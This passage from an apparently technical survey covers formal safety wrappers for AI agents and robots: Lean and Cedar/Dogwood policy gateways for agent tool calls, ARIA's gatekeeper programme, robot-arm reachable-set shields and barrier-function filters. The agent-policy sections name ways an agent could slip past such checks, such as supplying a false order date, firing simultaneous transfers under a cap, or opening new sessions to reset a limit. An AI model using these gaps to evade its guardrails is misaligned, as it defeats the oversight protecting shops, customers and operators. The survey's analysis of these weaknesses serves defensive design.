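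Lean can also search a list of possible changes to a refused call's arguments and return the first one for which it can prove that the policy allows the new call. It found a proved correction for 88 of the 252 recorded refusals that a change of argument might fix, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of those, the correction was to refund the original payment method, which is the change Garcia's request needs. But the proof shows only that the shop allows the new call, not that the customer wants it, and Garcia had asked for PayPal. An engineer has to define in advance which changes still count as what the customer wanted. Sankar and colleagues have so far run the search only on recordings, without giving its suggestions to an agent.

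Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing a tool call. A logic solver checks the unfinished call against the rules and the calls made so far. If the call would break a rule, the model goes back and writes something else. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. On open models, compliance averaged 37.8% with no guardrail and 82.3% with *AgentSpec* (2025), an earlier language for rules that combine a trigger, a condition and a response.

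Agent-C's gain in completed tasks cannot be compared directly with LeanGuard's loss because the two teams counted completed tasks differently. Kamath and colleagues counted a task for Agent-C only if the agent completed it without breaking the policy, so preventing a violation could itself turn a failure into a success. Sankar and colleagues measured completion and compliance separately for LeanGuard.

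### Cedar and AgentCore

AWS sells a wrapper of this kind as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools compares every call with rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for permissions. A rule that allows refunds below $500 looks roughly like this:

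```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

Like LeanGuard, the gateway refuses actions by default, and a single applicable forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. It also hides tools that the rules would never let the agent use.

AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that every Cedar evaluation finishes, usually in less than a millisecond, because the language has no loops and no memory. This simplicity also lets a program translate a set of rules into logical formulas and answer questions about every possible request, much as a verifier does for every input to a small neural network. The program can find a rule that never allows anything, such as one that requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status, or a permit rule that a forbid rule cancels completely.

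Comparing two versions of a policy is perhaps the most useful of these analyses, because people are bad at it. In one of AWS's examples, a shop gives a discount on orders of 50 items or more unless the order includes limited editions. Someone changes the exception to "limited editions, and more than 200 items". This narrows the exception, so the shop now gives more discounts, even though the added condition looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, for example, now gets a discount it was previously refused. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive. NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its software for confining agents, partly because such comparisons are decidable, meaning that a program can always settle them (Raman (2026), *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*).

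Cedar's developers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of that model, including that a forbid always overrides a permit, according to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024). Branscombe (2026), in *Cedar*, calls the engine that evaluates the rules "formally verified", but the engine that companies run is a separate program in the language Rust, and the evidence that it matches the model comes from tests. The developers give both the same randomly generated policies and requests and compare the answers. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed another 21. LeanGuard has no such gap between model and program in its decision procedure, because it executes the same Lean definitions that its theorems describe.

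Neither approach helps if a rule relies on the wrong evidence. AWS points out that a customer's status can come from a login token, which the model cannot change, whereas a call's arguments come from the model. Yet one of its example policies refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from the call's arguments. An agent could get a late refund approved by supplying a later order date, unless the refund tool checked the date itself. LeanGuard avoids this problem by looking up the order in the database.

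### Rules about sequences of calls

Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so it cannot express a limit such as "no more than $5,000 in transfers a day". AWS has released a second language, Dogwood, which adds conditions on earlier calls to Cedar's rules. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an easy mistake in writing Dogwood rules, which is to add up completed transfers instead of requested ones, a difference of one word. If an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment under a cap of $5,000, the total of completed transfers is zero at each check, and all three go through. When the rule adds up requested transfers instead, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the gateway refuses it.

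Adding up requests is safe but too strict, since it also counts refused ones. Suppose the agent next asks to transfer $500. The customer has moved $4,000, so this transfer would be within the cap, but the requests now total $6,500, so the rule refuses it. LeanGuard avoids both errors because its log counts the calls it has admitted, including those still in progress.

Dogwood's history covers a single session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that starting a new session starts a new count. Under a cap of $50,000 per session, an agent with two sessions could move $100,000. The cap limits total transfers only if something else controls how many sessions a caller can open.

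Engineers can also prove less about rules with conditions about the past. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automatic analysis does not work on such rules, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. An engineer can still use Cedar's analysis on rules about single calls, but must rely on review and testing for the rest.

### Errors in writing the rules

AWS offers a system that translates companies' existing English rules into formal ones. It splits a document into single rules, sets aside those it cannot enforce, and has a language model translate the rest. Conventional programs then check the translation. One confirms that every rule is well formed and refers to tools and arguments that exist. If the rules are in Cedar, another looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. The system returns any errors to the model, which tries again.

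Some requirements, such as "Always act in the customer's best financial interest", cannot be translated into a formal rule because they set no condition on any particular call. Others can be translated in more than one way. "No more than three transfers per hour" could apply to each caller or to each account, and a rule for either reading would pass every check. AWS says that validation does not confirm that a rule means what its author intended, and leaves that judgement to whoever is responsible for the document.

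In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) try to have this judgement made before the translation. In their example, a musician shares an album online with the rule that band members may download any track. One translation makes "band member" a user role, so members of any band could download the album. Later checks can't detect the mistake because they all use the same definition of a band member.

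Their system therefore breaks the requirements into small statements, which a person or a second language model approves one by one. It uses these statements to calculate *floors*, sets of requests that the final policy must allow, and *ceilings*, limits on what it may allow. A language model writes the policy, and Cedar's solver either proves that the policy stays within these bounds or returns a request that violates them. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, the system produced a policy that allowed exactly the right requests 178 times, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. The proofs ensure that the policy matches the approved statements, but they may not catch mistakes in the statements themselves.

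AWS released its newest tool, Greenlight, as a preview in December 2026. It drafts rules from a company's procedures and from logs of earlier calls. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that before anyone accepts a new rule, Greenlight shows which recorded calls the rule would have blocked. A manager can then see, for example, that the rule would have stopped legitimate refunds, which no proof about the rule could reveal.

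### From permissions to consequences

A permission rule does not predict what a call will cause. An agent managing an electricity grid might send a command that is properly authorised and within every numerical limit but still causes a blackout. Ruling that out requires a checker that can predict the command's effects.

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed such checkers in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, hired Dalrymple to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme on this idea. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety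 standards* (2024) describes the goal as a "gatekeeper" that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits in one application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials.

The monitor on the cart is a small example of a gatekeeper. Its world model is the braking equation, its specification is that the cart must not hit the wall, and its proof is the induction argument. Supporters and critics disagree about how far this approach can extend beyond carts.

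In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that formal verification can extend to the dangers that worry people most. Dickson argues that nobody can model a human body or a society accurately enough to prove that an action will not harm it, and that even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. Specification is also difficult, because someone would have to define "no serious harm to the public" mathematically before anyone could prove it.

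Supporters have several answers. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to, so that a proof covers a range of possible worlds and doesn't depend on a perfect model. ARIA's plan also confined each gatekeeper to one application, where the specification can list engineering limits instead of defining harm in general. Supporters also expect advanced AI to do much of the work of writing models and proofs, making projects feasible that human experts could never finish. Dickson expected such help to come only after AI had already become dangerous.

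The first answer is right in principle, but a proof that covers more possible worlds permits fewer actions, just as allowing for a wet floor made the cart's monitor stricter on dry floors too. In its tests on DTap, for example, LeanGuard refused 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do. Nearly half of these were general commands to a computer's operating system, whose effects are far easier to predict than those of a new drug. A gatekeeper that must refuse any action whose effects it cannot predict may therefore have to refuse nearly everything in medicine or politics.

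Restricting the application is a stronger answer where good models exist. Engineers have long used equations to predict how a power grid will respond to a fault, and they can compare the predictions with measurements. But the restriction gives up much of the original ambition, because a gatekeeper for a grid offers no protection against an agent that helps design a pathogen. Language models have become much better at writing proofs, but a model of an epidemic also needs data about how people behave, which better proofs do not supply.

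ARIA had planned to award a single £18 million grant to a new organisation that would develop the machine learning for a general-purpose way of building gatekeepers, but it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that the team had expected it would probably choose none of the applicants. Judging by the last four or five leading models, the team thought many of the capabilities the grant was meant to produce would soon exist anyway.

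The programme has since narrowed to developing mathematical tools for assurance and applying them to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann now directs it, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change, not the critics' objections. Those objections are nonetheless weakest in cybersecurity, because a program's code largely determines what it does, and engineers can verify much of its behaviour without modelling a body or a society.

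## Reachable sets that protect people near robot arms

Engineers can accurately predict how a robot arm will move during the fraction of a second it needs to stop, but not how a person working next to it will move. A safety proof therefore has to cover everything the person might do in that time, which means computing a reachable set.

### From one prediction to all possible ones

The *reachable set* of a system at time t contains every state that the system could be in at that time. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, define it for a system whose state x changes according to an equation of the form

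dx/dt = f(x, u, w)

Here u is the input, such as the commands to a robot's motors, and w is any disturbance. Let χ(t; x₀, u, w) be the state at time t if the system starts in x₀ and goes through particular histories of inputs and disturbances. The reachable set is then

X(t) = { χ(t; x₀, u, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, and u(τ) ∈ U and w(τ) ∈ W at every time τ up to t }

where X₀, U and W contain all the allowed starting states, inputs and disturbances. If no state in X(t) breaks a safety rule, nothing the system is allowed to do can break the rule at time t.

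For most systems, nobody can compute the reachable set X(t) exactly, so engineers compute an over-approximation. As a result, the robot sometimes brakes for a position that the person could not have reached.

*SARA shield*, the wrapper that Thumm and colleagues built, encloses each link of the robot and each part of the person's body in a *capsule*. A capsule is the set of all points within a certain radius of a line segment, so it looks like a cylinder with rounded ends. Suppose a forearm fits in a capsule with a radius of 0.05 m, and no part of it moves faster than 1.6 m/s. After 0.1 s, no point of the forearm is more than 0.16 m from where it started, so a capsule around the same segment with a radius of 0.21 m must contain it. This capsule also includes positions that the forearm can't reach while attached to the elbow. But the collision test is very quick, because two capsules overlap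 exactly when the shortest distance between their segments is no more than the sum of their radii.

### One cycle of the shield

The basic design comes from *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022), which requires the arm to come to a complete stop before anyone can touch it.

1. The learned component proposes a goal for the arm, and the shield plans an *intended motion* towards it.
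2. The shield takes only the next short step of the intended motion and appends a stopping motion, which brakes the arm along the same path.
3. It divides the combined motion into short time intervals. For each interval, it computes the capsules of the arm and the person and tests whether any of them overlap.
4. If none do, the arm makes the intended step and the shield stores the new stopping motion. Otherwise the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed the test.

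The arm starts at rest and always has a verified stop available, so the induction argument for wrappers applies, with standstill as the safe state. In the 2022 version, the learned component chose a new goal 5 times a second, while the shield ran its test 250 times a second. As with the cart, testing more often lets the arm brake later.

Thumm and Althoff tried this on a simulated arm that learned by trial and error to reach random positions. A human figure, animated from a motion recording, walked up to the arm's table and worked there. The shield reduced the share of episodes with a dangerous collision from about 20% to zero, and by the end of training the arm reached about 65% of its goals with or without it. In a second test, the figure blocked the direct path. Only the shielded arm learned to get round it, because collisions no longer cut its practice short. Since all the human movement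 came from one recording with small random shifts, the absence of dangerous collisions mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The rule also allows a person to bump into the arm once it has stopped, which happened in about 10% of the episodes with random goals.

### How much distance a full stop needs

Suppose the arm is moving straight towards a person at 1 m/s and needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. The person can approach at 1.6 m/s. The sensor reports the person's position 0.05 s late, with an error of up to 0.02 m. The person can keep walking during both the delay and the braking, and so may cover

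1.6 × (0.05 + 0.3) = 0.56 m

Adding the arm's own movement and the measurement error gives the required distance:

0.56 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.73 m

The intended step before the stop adds less than 2 cm if it lasts 6 ms, as it did in Thumm and colleagues' tests on a real arm.

Most of the 0.73 m comes from the person's movement, so the time the arm takes to stop matters more than the distance it covers. At 0.5 m/s with the same brakes, the arm stops in 0.15 s and needs only 0.38 m. Direction matters too. If the arm were moving straight away from the person at 1 m/s, 0.43 m would be enough. The shield accounts for direction automatically because it tests the path the arm will follow.

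### Allowing gentle contact

People who share a task with a robot often come closer than 0.73 m, and a robot that stops every time gets little done. SARA shield therefore allows contact with a moving arm if the arm's kinetic energy is below a limit for the body part it might hit. The arm then only has to slow down enough by the time contact becomes possible.

The limits distinguish *free contact*, in which the body part can give way, from *clamping*, in which the arm presses it against a table, a wall or another part of the robot. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which serious skin injuries needed impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher in free contact than in clamping. The shield assumes clamping unless it can rule it out, which it can do if any one of these conditions fails:

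- The body part can reach both the arm and the other surface.
- The gap between them is no wider than the body part.
- Some point on the arm is moving towards the surface.

The last condition has to cover the whole arm, because the point nearest a wall may be moving away from it while another point swings towards it. If two hands could be in the same gap, the shield adds their widths together.

The energy limits, in joules, also depend on the shape of the tool. Thumm and colleagues list limits for four shapes, including these two:

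| Body part | Blunt tool, free or clamped | Edged tool, free | Edged tool, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A moving mass m has kinetic energy ½mv². In a collision the relevant mass is the arm's *effective mass*, which depends on its posture and on where and in which direction it hits. Thumm and colleagues calculated 4.26 kg for one of their tests. With this mass, the arm in the example has 2.1 J at 1 m/s, which is above every limit in the table. To be allowed to touch a free hand with an edged tool, it must slow to 0.42 m/s. The same brakes do this in 0.174 s over 0.124 m, so the required distance is

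1.6 × (0.05 + 0.174) + 0.124 + 0.02 ≈ 0.50 m

If the tool could clamp the person's hand, the robot arm would have to slow to 0.10 m/s, and the distance would be 0.68 m, hardly less than for a full stop. For a blunt tool and the person's lower arm, the distance would be only 0.26 m.

### Measured speed and force

Thumm and colleagues measured how much work a robot arm gets done under different safety rules. They recorded six people doing five three-minute tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, within reach of a stationary arm. They then simulated an arm moving objects near the recorded people and compared how much of its routine it completed under each rule with how much an arm that ignored the people completed.

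| Rule (blunt tool) | Routine completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop before any possible contact, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% |
| Full speed at a distance, 0.25 m/s when someone is near | 64.5% |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming a stationary person | 83.4% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
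| SARA shield | 92.6% |

SARA shield did almost as well with sharp tools, at 92.5%. The last two rows are meant to show the benefit of recognising free contact. A benefit makes sense for sharp tools, but the published limits for blunt tools are the same in free contact and clamping, so they do not explain the ten-point gain shown here.

The people in the recordings worked beside a stationary arm, so they had no reason to react to its movements. Thumm and colleagues repeated the comparison with people working beside a real moving arm that carried an edged tool. The arm completed 93.7% of the routine with SARA shield and 55.9% with the rule of stopping before contact.

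They also tested whether contact stays within the limits. For clamping, the arm pressed on a force gauge that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tried four tool shapes on five body parts, with five repetitions each, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded the limit. They gave the shield the simulated body part's position, so the test covered its control of the arm but not its ability to locate people.

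In the tests of free contact, the arm hit a pendulum 145 times. The height of each swing showed how much energy the pendulum had received, which was never more than the limit. Thumm and colleagues conclude that the arm's own energy was also below the limit, but this doesn't follow, because the pendulum can gain less energy than the arm had. In the faster collisions, it gained much less than the limit. They suggest that those collisions may not have been elastic, in which case some of the energy went into heat, sound or deformation. In a person, deformation causes injury. Hoffmann (2024) explains in a university lecture that ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work with people, assumes the worst case, in which the body part absorbs all the energy.

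### The ISO limits

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, did not cover people and robots working side by side. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO/TS 15066 added limits on force, pressure and speed for such work in 2016. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of that specification and includes both approaches described above, under the names *speed and separation monitoring* (stop before contact) and *power and force limiting* (allow gentle contact).

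Thumm and colleagues criticise two simple rules in the final draft of April 2024. One estimates the effective mass as half the robot's total mass, which earlier research found to be incorrect. The other, as they describe it, treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe in a reduced-speed mode. They are right that contact at such speeds can be unsafe. At 0.25 m/s, an effective mass of 4.26 kg has 0.13 J of kinetic energy, which exceeds the limit for the face and is more than six times the limit for clamping with an edged tool. An effective mass of 100 kg would have 3.1 J, nearly twice the limit for a blunt blow to the chest.

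However, the published standard requires more than a low speed. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists a reduced speed of no more than 250 mm/s as one required safety function and describes separate limits on force and pressure during contact. The table of contents in BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition, lists annexes on contact limits and on validating applications that allow contact. Both are guidance, whereas the annex on separation distance is a requirement.

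Engineers in *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a discussion on the robot maker Universal Robots' forum, disagree about whether 250 mm/s is a general speed limit. One reads the clause as a definition of reduced speed, which applies when an engineer relies on reduced speed to lower a risk. Another describes a padded gripper that, under the earlier rules, ran at 650 mm/s after a safety engineer measured its collision force. The criticism therefore applies more to people who treat 250 mm/s as sufficient by itself than to the standard as a whole.

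The standard also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can validate only a complete application. For example, replacing a blunt gripper with an edged tool lowers the energy limit for a clamped hand from 0.49 J to 0.02 J, even though the arm and its software stay the same.

ISO (2025) restricts the standard to industrial settings and excludes consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, and the hazards of arms on mobile platforms. Thumm and colleagues hope to extend their shield to mobile and humanoid robots, so they will need safety limits from another source.

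### What the proof assumes about people

SARA shield's proof makes two assumptions about how a person moves. The check for whether contact is possible assumes that the person can move at up to 1.6 m/s. The check for how hard the contact would be assumes that the person does not actively move into harmful contact, so the arm and the body part never approach each other faster than the arm is moving. Someone who reaches for an object without looking could violate this second assumption. If the arm moves at 0.42 m/s and a hand moves straight towards it at 1.6 m/s, their relative speed is 2.02 m/s. Impact energy grows with the square of this speed, so it is about 23 times what the shield allowed for.

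Thumm and colleagues point out that most methods that limit contact forces make the same assumption. Yet they classify the effective-mass method as not provably safe because it assumes a stationary person, although their own assumption for calculating collision energy is not much weaker.

The limit on human speed is also a convention. The 2022 shield used 2 m/s and SARA shield uses 1.6 m/s, both taken from ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machines. If the hand moved at 2 m/s, the full stop in the earlier example would need 0.87 m. If the shield allowed only 0.73 m, the arm would still be moving at 0.22 m/s when the hand reached it. A person who trips or grabs at a falling object may move faster than 2 m/s.

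The shield also assumes that it has a fixed map of every surface that could clamp someone. If a worker parks a trolley next to the arm, the shield may treat a hand trapped against the trolley as free to move and allow almost 19 times too much energy from an edged tool. The shield uses body widths that 95% of people do not exceed, and someone has to signal when an unusually large person is nearby. The limits for sharp tools assume that human skin behaves like an animal's dew claws. The error in the person's measured position must also have a known bound, which is easier to establish with a motion-tracking system than with an ordinary camera.

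### A probabilistic guarantee without a stop

Stopping is a natural fallback near people, but it can leave an arm stuck in a crowded bin. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, present a wrapper whose fallback moves the arm away from obstacles instead. It works with combinations of joint angles, each of which fixes the position of the whole arm. X-Safe samples 1,024 combinations close to the current one and uses a physics simulator to find out which would cause a collision. It cuts the colliding ones out of the region with flat boundaries, samples again, and repeats this up to 12 times until a statistical test passes. The result is a guarantee of the form

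P(more than a share ε of the region collides) ≤ δ

with ε = 2% and δ = 0.5%.

X-Safe then shrinks the learned component's proposed moves to fit the region. If the region extends only 60% as far as the longest allowed move in some direction, X-Safe multiplies every move in that direction by 0.6. The arm therefore slows down as it approaches an obstacle, even when the proposed move was already safe.

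This guarantee is much weaker than SARA shield's. The 2% is a share of the region, and it equals the chance of a collision only if the arm's moves are spread evenly across the region. But reaching for a can among other objects takes the arm toward places where collisions are likely. Beaudin and colleagues consider the assumption of even spread reasonable because the arm takes only one move from each region, and they add samples around the intended path.

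The guarantee also requires at least 2 ln(1/δ)/(ετ²) samples, where τ adjusts the statistical test and is set to 0.5. This comes to about 2,120, roughly twice the 1,024 that Beaudin and colleagues list, so their settings as printed do not support the stated 0.5%.

Unlike a Simplex fallback, which has its own proof, X-Safe's fallback has no guarantee. X-Safe's fallback takes over when the region has failed the statistical test, and it steers the arm towards the centre of that same region. In simulation, X-Safe used the fallback for about 4% of time steps. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with a simple stop, the share of tasks completed fell from 66% to 44%.

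X-Safe nevertheless performed well in tests. In 200 simulated attempts to pick up a can from a cluttered bin, the unprotected arm was in collision for 31.3% of time steps. RAIL, an earlier wrapper based on reachable sets, reduced this to 0.8%, and X-Safe reduced it to 0.04%. Both wrappers also lowered the task completion rate, from 73.3% to 53.2% with RAIL and 66.4% with X-Safe. On a real arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the unprotected system collided in all 25 runs, and X-Safe collided in none of its 25. However, with only 25 clean runs, we can be 99% confident only that the collision rate in such runs is below about 17%.

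X-Safe assumes that obstacles stay still while the arm moves, and Beaudin and colleagues leave human motion to future work. Its fallback could be dangerous near people, because an arm backing away from a box might hit someone who has just stepped behind the arm.

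## Barrier functions and safety value functions

The robot-arm wrappers in the previous section predict the next stretch of movement every time the learned component proposes an action. Engineers can do much of this work in advance by finding a function that measures how safe each state is. The wrapper then only has to calculate how an action would change the function's value. Barrier functions and safety value functions are both functions of this kind. Engineers call a wrapper that uses one a *safety filter*, because it passes safe actions and changes or replaces unsafe ones.

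### The barrier condition

A *barrier function* h assigns each state a number, which is 0 or more inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. A system that starts in the set stays there as long as h never drops below 0. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s by the mathematician Nagumo, which requires only that h is not falling when it reaches 0. A filter based on that rule alone would do nothing until the last moment. The modern condition applies throughout the safe set:

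dh/dt ≥ −γh

The *gain* γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches 0. If h starts at 0.2 and γ is 1 per second, h is at least 0.074 after one second and 0.027 after two, and it never reaches 0. The function h is a barrier function if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that meets the condition. Ames and colleagues allow γh to be replaced by any increasing function of h that is 0 at h = 0, but a constant gain is a common choice, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026).

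The cart from the second section is now 0.45 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 2 m/s². If h is the distance d to the wall, the condition cannot separate safe commands from unsafe ones. This is because d changes at a rate of −v, where v is the speed, regardless of the cart's current acceleration, so the control does not appear in the condition. With a gain of 1, the condition is −1 ≥ −0.45, which is false whatever the command. With a gain of 5, it is −1 ≥ −2.25, which is true even if the cart accelerates as hard as it can.

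Distance minus stopping distance works better. With b for the maximum braking rate,

h = d − v²/2b = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2

If the cart's acceleration is a, which is negative when it brakes, then

dh/dt = −v − va/b = −v(1 + a/b)

This derivative does contain the control. Full braking makes it 0, so an allowed action exists whenever h ≥ 0, which makes h a barrier function. With a gain of 1, the condition becomes −(1 + a/2) ≥ −0.2, or a ≤ −1.6, so the cart must brake at 1.6 m/s² or harder.

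The safe set of this function is the recoverable set R from the Simplex design. Ames and colleagues extend the idea to any backup manoeuvre by defining h as the smallest margin the system would ever have if it started the manoeuvre now. For the cart, h is the distance left after full braking. Few machines have such a simple formula. For the others, the engineer can either simulate the manoeuvre from each state, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of dimensions grows, or search for a polynomial that meets the conditions.

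### The nearest safe action

The filter changes the learned component's proposal u₀ as little as it can. At each moment it solves the problem

minimise |u − u₀|² over actions u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

If the learned component proposes accelerating the cart at 1 m/s², the filter brakes at 1.6 m/s² instead. If the component proposes braking at 1.8 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged.

Suppose a robot moves in two dimensions, its command is its velocity, a flat obstacle is 0.3 m ahead, and h is the distance to it. With a gain of 1, the robot may approach at no more than 0.3 m/s. If the learned component proposes 1 m/s forwards and 0.5 m/s to the left, the nearest allowed velocity is 0.3 m/s forwards and 0.5 m/s to the left. The robot slows its approach but keeps its sideways motion, whereas a simple switch to a fallback would replace the whole command. For most robots the condition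 is linear in the action, so finding the nearest allowed action is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and that has at most one solution.

The gain determines how early the filter steps in. For the cart at 0.45 m, a gain of 5 would require no braking but forbid acceleration, and a gain of 7.5 or more would allow full acceleration. All these choices are safe in theory, because the theory assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously. A real computer acts at intervals, so *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a condition on the next state instead:

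h(next state) ≥ (1 − s) × h(present state)

where s is more than 0 and at most 1. With s = 1, the next state only has to be safe, which is the rule that the cart's monitor followed in the second section. At checks 0.1 s apart, it would allow full acceleration from 0.45 m. With s = 0.1, the cart would have to brake at about 1.57 m/s² or harder, close to the continuous answer for a gain of 1.

### Filters with no answer, and filters that get stuck

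A badly chosen condition can require more than the machine can do. Ames and colleagues describe a way to use distance itself for the cart, by constraining its second derivative. In its simplest form, the rule is

a ≤ p²d − 2pv

where p is a number the engineer chooses, at least v/d at the start. Here v/d is 2.22. With p = 4, the cart must brake at 0.8 m/s² or harder. With p = 2.5, which is also above the minimum, it must brake at 2.19 m/s², and its brakes can't. The quadratic program then has no solution, although the cart could still stop in time.

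Safety conditions can also conflict. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives linear programming tests for whether a filter has an allowed action at every state in a region. The tests apply to machines with linear equations of motion and linear safety limits. Unless this is shown, the invariance proof assumes that an allowed action exists at every step, and the engineer has to decide separately what the machine does when there is none.

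A filter that can always find a safe command may still prevent the robot from finishing its task. If the goal is straight behind the flat obstacle, the learned component may keep proposing to drive forwards. The filter then slows the robot to a near standstill in front of the obstacle, where it stays. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses three such problems, which can all occur without violating the safety condition: the filtered system gets stuck, as in this example, circles forever, or moves away without limit.

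### Safety value functions

Someone has to find a barrier function, and a poor one may exclude states that are perfectly safe. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* instead computes the best possible function from the equations of motion. The function V satisfies

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

In this equation, h(s) is the margin in the present state s, so for the cart it can be the distance to the wall. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. This is the lower of the current margin and the smallest later margin.

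V appears on both sides of the equation, so a program starts with V = h everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side until V stops changing. For the cart at 0.45 m and 1 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, the value starts at 0.45. Five updates lower it to 0.36, 0.29, 0.24, 0.21 and finally 0.20, which is the distance left after full braking. This final value matches the barrier function above because braking is the safest action for this cart.

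The states with V of 0 or more form the winning region that a shield computes, and V also gives the margin for each one. The equation can account for disturbances by assuming the worst one at each step. If the floor might be wet enough to halve the braking rate, the cart needs 0.5 m to stop in the worst case, so V is −0.05 and the state is already unsafe.

A filter can pass the proposed action if V of the next state is positive, and otherwise take the action whose next state has the highest V.

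### Why grids run out

The standard way to compute V is to divide the range of each state variable into points and store a value for every combination. With 31 points per variable, two variables give 961 combinations and four give about 920,000. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a fast solver for graphics processors and reports its run times on such grids. A four-variable problem, in which one vehicle tries to catch another, took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable. With 51 points it took 0.22 seconds, about 13 times as long for 7 times as many combinations, partly because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps.

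Such computations used to take minutes or hours. At the new speed, a robot with few state variables can recompute V when the wind or the friction changes, instead of relying on a table computed before the mission. Weekly and Bayen have not yet tested the solver as a safety filter on a robot under changing conditions. They say that the exponential growth remains and that four dimensions is a ceiling for their method. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. A grid with 31 points per variable would have about 8 × 10²⁰ cells, and at the same speed per cell the computation would take over 400,000 years.

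A grid also only approximates V. On the four-dimensional problems, the new solver's values differed from those of a standard program by about 0.35 at the same resolution, on a scale of about 2.6. Near the boundary of the safe set, such differences can change a verdict from safe to unsafe. A filter that relies on the grid therefore needs an extra margin, and a formal guarantee needs a proven bound on the error.

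### Verifying a learned value function

When the state has too many dimensions for a grid, researchers use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that approximates V. They can learn a barrier function the same way. Neither learned function guarantees anything until someone verifies it. The network may be wrong in states that training rarely visited. Training also usually gives less weight to margins in the distant future, so even a perfectly trained network would solve a slightly different equation from the one that defines V.

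Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, verify a network that scores a state and an action together. They treat scores of 0 or below as safe, and they prove that the filter works if two conditions hold for every pair that the network scores as safe:

- The state breaks no safety rule.
- In the state that the action leads to, at least one further action also has a safe score.

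Together, these conditions give the same induction as for any wrapper. The verifier turns each condition into a search for a counterexample, using an exact encoding like those for small networks in the third section. To avoid searching over every further action, Li and colleagues train a second network to suggest one. If its suggestion has a safe score, a safe action exists. This shortcut never accepts a bad network, but it can reject a good one, because another action might still be safe when the suggested one fails the check.

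When the search finds a counterexample, Li and colleagues retrain the network on it and try again. Ordinary networks trained this way learn to score more and more states as unsafe until they score none as safe, which satisfies both conditions but makes the filter useless. Li and colleagues avoid this with a network that processes the state in one branch and the state and action in another, then multiplies the two branches' outputs.

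The tests compared both designs on a cart-like system in one and two dimensions, a steered vehicle and a two-joint arm. The ordinary network's verified safe set was empty in all four cases. The new design's sets ranged in size from 0.47 to 0.69, apparently as shares of the possible states and actions. For the one-dimensional system, the true safe set could also be computed, and the verified set was smaller.

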